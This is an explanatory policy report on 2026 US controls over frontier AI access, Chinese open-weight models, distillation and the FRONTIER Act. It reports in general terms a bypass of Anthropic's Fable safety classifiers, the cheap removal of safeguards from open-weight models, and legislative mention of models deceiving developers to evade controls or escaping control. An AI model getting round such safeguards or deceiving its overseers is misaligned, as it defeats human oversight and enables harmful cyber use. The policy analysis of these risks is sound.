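# US policy on access to frontier AI models, Chinese open-weight models, and the export of American AI

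## What is being decided, and what terms does the debate use?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. American companies make the leading ones, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. In 2026 the US government had to decide how tightly to control who may use the most capable American models, and whether to restrict the Chinese models that American businesses download and run for themselves. It also wanted the rest of the world to adopt American AI, so it had to decide what to offer foreign buyers and on what conditions.

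The export drive came first. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan and an executive order on exporting the American AI "technology stack", according to New Space Economy's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Promote Advanced AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). Control over access came later and more hurriedly. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), Congress and the administration began with a hands-off approach and turned to limits on foreign access after the San Francisco company Anthropic released two models, Mythos and Fable. Chinese models had worried officials since 2025, but by late 2026 the government had warned about them more than it had restricted them. CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy, called the result "whiplash" because the government keeps swinging between strong controls and the fear that controls will help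 China catch up.

### Who decides

The president acts mainly through executive orders, which tell agencies how to use powers they already have. Inside the White House, the National Security Council, the National Cyber Director, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy under Michael Kratsios all work on AI.

The Commerce Department runs most of the offices and programs that carry out these policies. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models. Commerce also runs the American AI Exports Program, which supports packages of American technology for sale abroad, so the same department both restricts and promotes American AI.

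Treasury has a larger role in these decisions than its name suggests. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, the Treasury Secretary is listed first among the officials who design a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release, and also sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Commerce is only consulted on this work. In November, BIS (2026), a Commerce agency, announced a new rule on Chinese access to American chips, and its press release unusually described the text as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury and Commerce were quarrelling at the time. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said Commerce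 acted late against a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and that President Trump acknowledged the tension.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, uses a classified test of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", the models the review scheme is for. The government and the developer then choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model before its general release. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, helps design the scheme.

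Congress writes the underlying statutes and controls funding, but so far it has mostly investigated and drafted legislation. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists the choices that the June order left open for legislators, including whether testing before release should stay voluntary and who pays for the clearinghouse. In April 2026, two House committees opened an inquiry into Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). Their November report makes nonbinding recommendations.

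### Closed and open-weight models

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers called its weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. Much of the policy debate is about who has the weights.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers that it or a cloud company controls, and customers send requests to the model over the internet. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can log, filter or refuse it. The developer can also close an account, patch a weakness or withdraw the model altogether. In June 2026, the Commerce Department demanded a licence for any foreign person's use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), so it switched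 both models off for everyone. A developer can always revoke access to a closed model, but it may not be able to distinguish between users as precisely as a government wants.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", though the training data and code may stay private. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that once the weights are out, the developer cannot revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Amodei sells closed models and has an interest in the argument, but these points describe how the technology works. Users can also remove the safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, its joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of doing so for one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars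 of computing. The committees added that users can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products, which makes the copies hard to trace.

The same permanence attracts businesses, because nobody can withdraw a model they have already downloaded or change the terms on that copy. Not everyone accepts that closed models are safer overall. In a public letter that CEPA describes, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and more than three dozen other companies argued that intruders can breach closed systems too, that these systems can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

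### The companies and their models

The debate constantly refers to two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic makes the Claude models, including Fable, which it sells generally, and Mythos, which it reserves for approved organisations because it can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI makes the GPT series, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the OpenAI model compared with Chinese models in the summer of 2026. Nvidia also matters because it designs the chips that most of these models run on.

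Four Chinese families matter most here:

- DeepSeek, from the company of the same name, whose success in early 2025 Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) calls the "DeepSeek moment".
- Qwen, from the e-commerce and cloud group Alibaba.
- Kimi, from the start-up Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 revived talk of a ban in July 2026.
- GLM, from Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai.

The divide between closed and open models only roughly matches the divide between American and Chinese ones, though much of the debate treats them as the same. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Axios that there was "a huge overlap between the best open-source models and the best Chinese models" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). But Chan's testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), lists American open-weight models from Google (Gemma), OpenAI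 and Nvidia (Nemotron), while noting that most top American models stay closed. Whether a model is open or closed matters in practice because the review scheme that the White House settled in August 2026 covers only closed models that companies volunteer.

### Three ways to use a Chinese model

An American firm that "uses DeepSeek" may be doing any of three quite different things.

A firm may use a Chinese open-weight model through the developer's own service, by way of an app, a website or an API (a connection by which one program sends requests to another). The firm's prompts then travel to servers in China, where national security law can compel the developer to hand them over. The firm also depends on the developer's security. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* reports that in January 2025 the security company Wiz Research found a DeepSeek database open to the public, with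 more than a million lines of chat histories and secret access keys. An open-weight model used this way works like a closed one, because the Chinese developer can log requests, change the model or turn it off.

The firm may also use an American cloud host, which downloads the weights, runs them in its own data centres and charges for access. Airbnb does something similar for customer support, running customised Qwen models on a US provider's infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Alibaba does not receive the prompts, and Airbnb told the committees that it had paid no Chinese developer. The host, however, is an American company that the government can regulate. Axios reported that in 2025 the administration considered an order allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted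 liability for breaches.

Finally, the firm can run the weights on its own servers. No outside company then needs to see the prompts, and outsiders have little way of knowing that the firm uses the model at all. This option requires the most equipment. Compare the Cloud's *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation* (2026) gives the developer's figure of 1.6 trillion parameters (another word for weights) for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026. A firm that wants to use a model that large has a reason to rent from a host instead, though smaller versions need less equipment.

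The route affects where the data goes, but not the model itself. The House committees accepted that running models inside the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, as the news agency IANS reported in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). But any bias or weakness that a developer has trained into the weights remains when the model runs in an American data centre. Objections about data therefore apply mainly to the developer's own service, while objections about how the model behaves apply to all three routes.

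Some users do not know they are using any of these routes. Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot and sold it under its own name. Customers learned of the model's origin only after an independent developer identified it.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a large number of prompts to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model on the pairs to imitate it. Distillation is an ordinary technique that companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The federal agencies that complain of Chinese distillation also recognise the technique as legitimate and useful in research, according to *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* in Intelligence Community News.

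The complaint is about large-scale distillation without permission. Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with the companies they accuse, made the accusation early in 2026. Kratsios repeated it for the White House in an April memo, which Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The NSA, CISA and the FBI followed in September with a joint advisory. According to a summary by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024.

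Chan told Congress that the distillation campaigns were serious and that the government should prevent them, but also that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories had published real innovations of their own.

Distillation uses a model's answers and doesn't require access to its weights. Even if a company keeps its weights completely secure, anyone with enough accounts can use the model's answers to copy some of its abilities. This is one reason people who worry about Chinese open-weight models also care about who gets access to closed American ones.

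### Export control in its simplest form

According to GAO, the congressional audit office, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce keep a list of sensitive goods, software and technology and require a licence to export them. A licence is the government's permission for a transaction, and the government can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. In January 2026, for example, BIS began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, provided the seller met certain security requirements (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

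If a company in California releases controlled technology to a foreign national in its own office, US law treats the release as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". The June directive on Mythos and Fable therefore applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, until a second letter exempted them for Mythos 5.

The Entity List names foreign organisations, including Zhipu, to which nobody may send US goods or technology covered by the listing without a licence. The listing restricts exports to Zhipu, not American downloads of its GLM models, and it has not stopped Zhipu from publishing its weights. In 2025, Commerce also considered listing other Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*.

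Officials designed these rules for things that move, but people can use a closed model remotely without the model moving. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), described the June directive as a break with that position. It added that Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked it.

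The November rule on chips takes the more conventional approach of controlling hardware. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips when they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also removed the control-list entry for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in its last days and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

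Since autumn 2026, some government documents have used "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI". For example, the BIS release on the chip rule uses "SI chips" to mean advanced AI chips.

### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

- January 2025: DeepSeek's open-weight models draw worldwide attention.
- January 2025: Commerce issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with controls on advanced chips and some model weights.
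- 13 May 2025: Commerce announces that it will not enforce that rule, a step that GAO reviews in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).
- July 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan and an order on exporting American AI.
- 23 April 2026: The White House accuses China-based companies of industrial-scale distillation.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
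- 12 June 2026: Commerce requires a licence for foreign access to Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic disables both.
- August 2026: The administration settles a voluntary review framework for closed models.
- 8 September 2026: The NSA, CISA and the FBI issue their advisory on Chinese distillation.
- 19 November 2026: The BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect.
- 20 November 2026: Two House committees publish their report on Chinese models in American companies.
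- December 2026: Public comment on the BIS rule continues, with a deadline of 19 January 2027.

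## How has Washington controlled access to American frontier models?

Anthropic limited access to its most capable model before the government did. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. The government intervened from June onwards, using a different policy tool almost every time. It tried a voluntary review scheme, then a licence requirement aimed at one company, then an informal request to another.

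### Limits set by developers

On 9 June Anthropic released one model as two products. Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

Fable's safeguards rely heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like harmful security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the filter should then reach only harmless material, not the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, a policy it concedes is unpopular with them.

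Anthropic had picked its Mythos partners and knew who they were, but it did not know the nationality of everyone using Fable, which became a serious problem within three days of the launch.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had tightened its own limits again, pausing general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause does not bind competitors, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

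### Executive Order 14409

According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, an early draft of the White House order would have required a 90-day government review before the release of covered models, and the White House pulled that draft on 21 May. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June made the review voluntary and limited it to 30 days.

The order gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build the classified benchmark and design the review framework. The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so the order would not cover a model that was dangerous only in some other field, such as biology. The NSA director decides which models are covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The threshold is also classified, and officials share it with developers "as appropriate". A company may therefore not know while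 training a model whether it will be covered.

A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners. Under the order's text, the government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", and the Congressional Research Service reads the order the same way. Press reports often misdescribe this timing. S&P Global (2026), for example, reported that developers could share models up to 30 days before public release. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, attributes a similar version to the White House's fact sheet.

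The order puts no limit on how long trusted partners may have a model to themselves. A developer that followed every step could give a model to the government, wait 30 days, give it to trusted partners, and then wait again before selling it to anyone else.

Early access is also meant to let defenders find and repair their weaknesses before attackers have equally good models. The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

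Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. But a later section preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, Commerce used one of those powers to require a licence for two models.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Under export rules, foreign persons are people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and organisations incorporated abroad.

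The letter did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately and left the company no time to find a way to check nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, explains part of the difficulty. Many people use a model only through an internal tool, a sales platform or an automated agent that sends requests in the background, and the developer may see only a business account, not which employee is behind the request. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

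The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable to do some security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the administration's side as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the export control was a reluctant last resort against a grave danger. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also blamed Anthropic's response.

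Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He would not confirm a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

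Anthropic disputed nearly all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the letter. The company said the government had given no written details of its concern. It argued that the bypass had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It added that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such techniques, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

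By 30 June Anthropic had results to support the comparison. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an older Claude model and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Anthropic's first statement had left out that, in one case, Fable also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

The tests are Anthropic's own, and the company had a strong commercial reason to play down the danger. If the results are right, the directive denied foreigners something a Chinese model already offered them. The government could answer that its main concern was what the next bypass might expose, since Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and that nobody had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

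Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over an attempt to label it a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. These facts make the directive hard to treat as a purely technical judgment, though Rozenshtein does not conclude that it was a punishment.

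Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners, American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again, but Fable remained unavailable. Commerce then lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). In its own, longer list of commitments, the company promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for government research, and advance copies of its threat reports.

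It had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during coding and debugging. When Fable blocks a request, it now notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

Part of the trouble in June was that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do to use it, and how easy it is to discover. A technique that only reproduces what weaker models already do would score low on the first measure.

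Some earlier partners still lacked access to Mythos 5 after the licence requirement was lifted. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government on when to restore access for the wider group of domestic and foreign organisations in Glasswing. Officials therefore kept some influence over who could use the model.

### The legal basis

Commerce normally makes export rules through a public process. In urgent cases it can instead send one company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that these letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. He said the Anthropic letter had gone through no interagency review.

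The letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering items that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave that concern some factual basis. But the letter applied to every foreign person, so Canadians, for example, also needed a licence, and the firm knew of no precedent for such a broad requirement.

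It is also doubtful whether Anthropic had exported anything. The deemed-export rule applies when someone "releases" controlled technology to a foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a release has to reveal the technology itself, and cites BIS's 2016 statement that potential access is not enough. A person who prompts Fable gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release.

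Commerce could argue that access to a model slowly hands over the technology, because users can distill the model. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A programmer can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations exclude that running version from the deemed-export rule. The essay argues that the chance of distillation should likewise not turn access to a model into a controlled release.

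Rozenshtein suggested a different theory, in which the model's answers are the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattack. An answer that explained how to build such a tool might therefore be controlled technology, and the model would certainly have released it to the user. This theory avoids the difficulty about weights and code, but it only supports a control on dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. The Harvard essay adds that the letter named the two models but no particular outputs.

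A control on weights alone would have been easier to defend in court, because weights are clearly technology. But it would have done little to restrict customers' access, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. It would instead have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the weakness. Commerce was also not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's entry for weights.

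Using other statutes to control access to models also raises problems. The Treasury already uses sanctions law to restrict the supply of some cloud services to Russia, but Congress barred the use of those powers against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, one day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay and Mayer Brown's analysis, which came out after the letter was published, both treat the claim to control remote use as new and doubtful. Their view deserves more weight because the letter turned out to target the models themselves and every foreign user. The pending bill on remote access, which the House passed in January, also supports their view.

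Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued over the controls on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

The episode still changed what developers can expect. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler, the head of BIS, replied that laboratories had now seen that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if they ignored the route set out in the June order. The order disclaims licensing, but Kessler was pointing to export licences as the consequence of not volunteering. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, also complained at the hearing that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

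### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was restricted in a similar way, though no licence requirement is known. OpenAI released it as a limited preview on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had asked OpenAI to restrict the model to vetted partners. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do and told them which organisations would receive it. According to 高, government officials approved access user by user.

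OpenAI described the restriction as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. The government cleared the model on 8 July, after twelve days.

OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it was deciding two weeks after a Commerce letter had taken its main competitor's best models off the market. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the White House was running a system of "soft compliance". In Ji's view, the programme is voluntary in name, but a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk.

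The staged release disrupted customers much less than the June suspension did. Businesses had to wait for GPT-5.6, whereas some had already built Fable into their products when they lost access to it.

### The unpublished August framework

The June order left the details of voluntary review to a framework due by 1 August. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described uncertainty in late July about what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme would really be voluntary. Officials said on 3 August that the framework was complete. The next day they went through it at the White House with staff from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies present agreed to it, though some participants were still discussing whether they needed another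 meeting to settle details.

The White House chose not to publish the framework, which many observers had expected to read. The June order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Most of what outsiders know about the framework therefore comes from people who attended the briefings, several of whom described its contents for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). A covered frontier model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", which gives officials considerable discretion. Many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the scheme.

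During the review, which lasts up to 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments with restricted employee access and detailed access logs. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they plan to release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves developers less time to change a model if the government finds a problem. Various officials share the review, and no single agency runs it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

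The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models once they are released. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption to POLITICO (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The exemption may not be permanent, since 高 reported that advisers had told companies the government would not test open-weight models for the time being.

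One argument for the exemption is that open models, as POLITICO noted, did not yet match the best closed ones. Another is that a voluntary American scheme has little hold over Chinese developers. But the exemption also covers American open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. The government has therefore arranged to examine only the models that a developer can still withdraw.

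Smaller laboratories objected to the secrecy because the largest companies could see the rules and they could not. By September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups was asking for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. Five Democratic senators asked the White House in a letter for its criteria and the grounds for the June export controls. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it that September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

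The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but would not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting President Trump. Its four points focus on independent audits and companies' internal controls. Duball described the result as continued self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. No revision of the August framework has become public since October, but the text is secret, so officials could change it without anyone outside the process noticing.

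### The NSA and cryptography research

On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency had made the request some weeks earlier, according to a summary of the report (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The NSA also wanted the companies to limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with it.

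Three days later, VandeHei (2026) gave a fuller account in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused.

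In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and they did not announce a pause.

On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*). The same day, DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency had not said whether it asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The NSA could have made that request and still believed that it was not slowing AI in general. Two news organisations have reported the request, so it probably happened, but the government has not confirmed it.

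If the reports are right, the government is now intervening at an earlier stage than it did in June. The Fable directive restricted who could use a finished model, while a research pause limits what a company may learn. Neither account identifies a law that would have required the companies to comply.

VandeHei also claimed that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". That would be close to the licensing that the June order disclaims. VandeHei approved of the practice, though he compared it to "a secret regulatory regime". The article does not name the models or explain how the administration stopped them.

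## How tightly should frontier model access be controlled?

In the summer of 2026 the government used voluntary review, a licence requirement and private requests, and developers could not know beforehand which they would face. Congress could make one of these the rule, or choose something looser or tighter. The options differ mainly in who decides, on what evidence, how fast, and whether anyone can appeal.

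| Option | Who decides | Evidence | Time | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers decide alone | The company | Its own tests | The company chooses | None |
| Voluntary review under published rules | The company, after government testing | Tests against criteria that anyone can read | Up to 30 days in the June order | Unnecessary, since the company can release anyway |
| Early access for defenders | The company and officials together | The model's cyber abilities and each partner's role in defence | No limit in the June order; 12 days for GPT-5.6 | None for organisations left out |
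| Identity checks and tiers by user | The company, using its own categories or the government's | Each user's identity, employer and purpose | A check before each user's first access | The company's own review |
| Emergency suspension with safeguards | The Commerce Secretary, in the FRONTIER Act | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Immediate; at most 45 days for a provisional order | An expedited hearing |
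| Approval by statute before release | A federal regulator | Tests by the government or by outside assessors | Until the regulator approves | Depends on the statute |

Letting developers decide who can use their models allows the fastest releases, though some developers hold back anyway. Anthropic limited access to Mythos without being told to. But a competitor with the same test results could have released its model to the public, and nobody outside the company could have stopped the release in time.

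The White House could turn its August framework into voluntary review under published rules by releasing the text. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Releasing the text would answer both questions without giving officials any new power.

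Early access helps defenders only if they can use the extra time. A large bank may be able to patch its systems in two weeks, but a rural hospital may have nobody to do the work and gains little unless someone else passes on the fixes.

Identity checks let a developer offer the same underlying model to different people on different terms, as Anthropic already does with Fable and Mythos. They work best with a short list of known organisations and are much harder to apply when a model is on general sale, as Anthropic found in June. Stricter checks also require honest users to give up some privacy, and attackers can get around them by borrowing or stealing accounts.

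The two tightest options are an emergency power to stop sales of a model and a requirement for government approval before sale. If officials do nothing, a model stays on sale under the first option but off sale under the second. With an approval requirement, an understaffed agency would either delay releases or approve models it had barely tested. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warned that such a requirement would have real force only if CAISI could keep pace with every frontier release. It added that, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry.

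### The bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft's definitions with those in California and New York law and found them close, with some gaps. For example, the draft's list of serious incidents left out a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law.

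The two sponsors rewrote the draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced in July with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan said the new version would override state rules only on the catastrophic risks it addresses. That change won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft.

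The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places more duties on larger developers. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Every developer of such a model must publish a report on it by its release and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must keep a government-licensed assessor with access to their records, staff and systems. Penalties can reach $1 million a day.

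Under this bill, developers don't need permission to release a model, but the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". There must be a risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

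The Secretary normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip both if the danger is too imminent. The Secretary can issue a provisional order before making the full finding, but it lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, a final order usually lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed. The Secretary can also target an order at particular people, uses or channels of access, which is much harder to do cleanly under export law.

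The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, considered the July bill unusually promising. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that it let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. The group also complained that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the market for assessors would take years to build.

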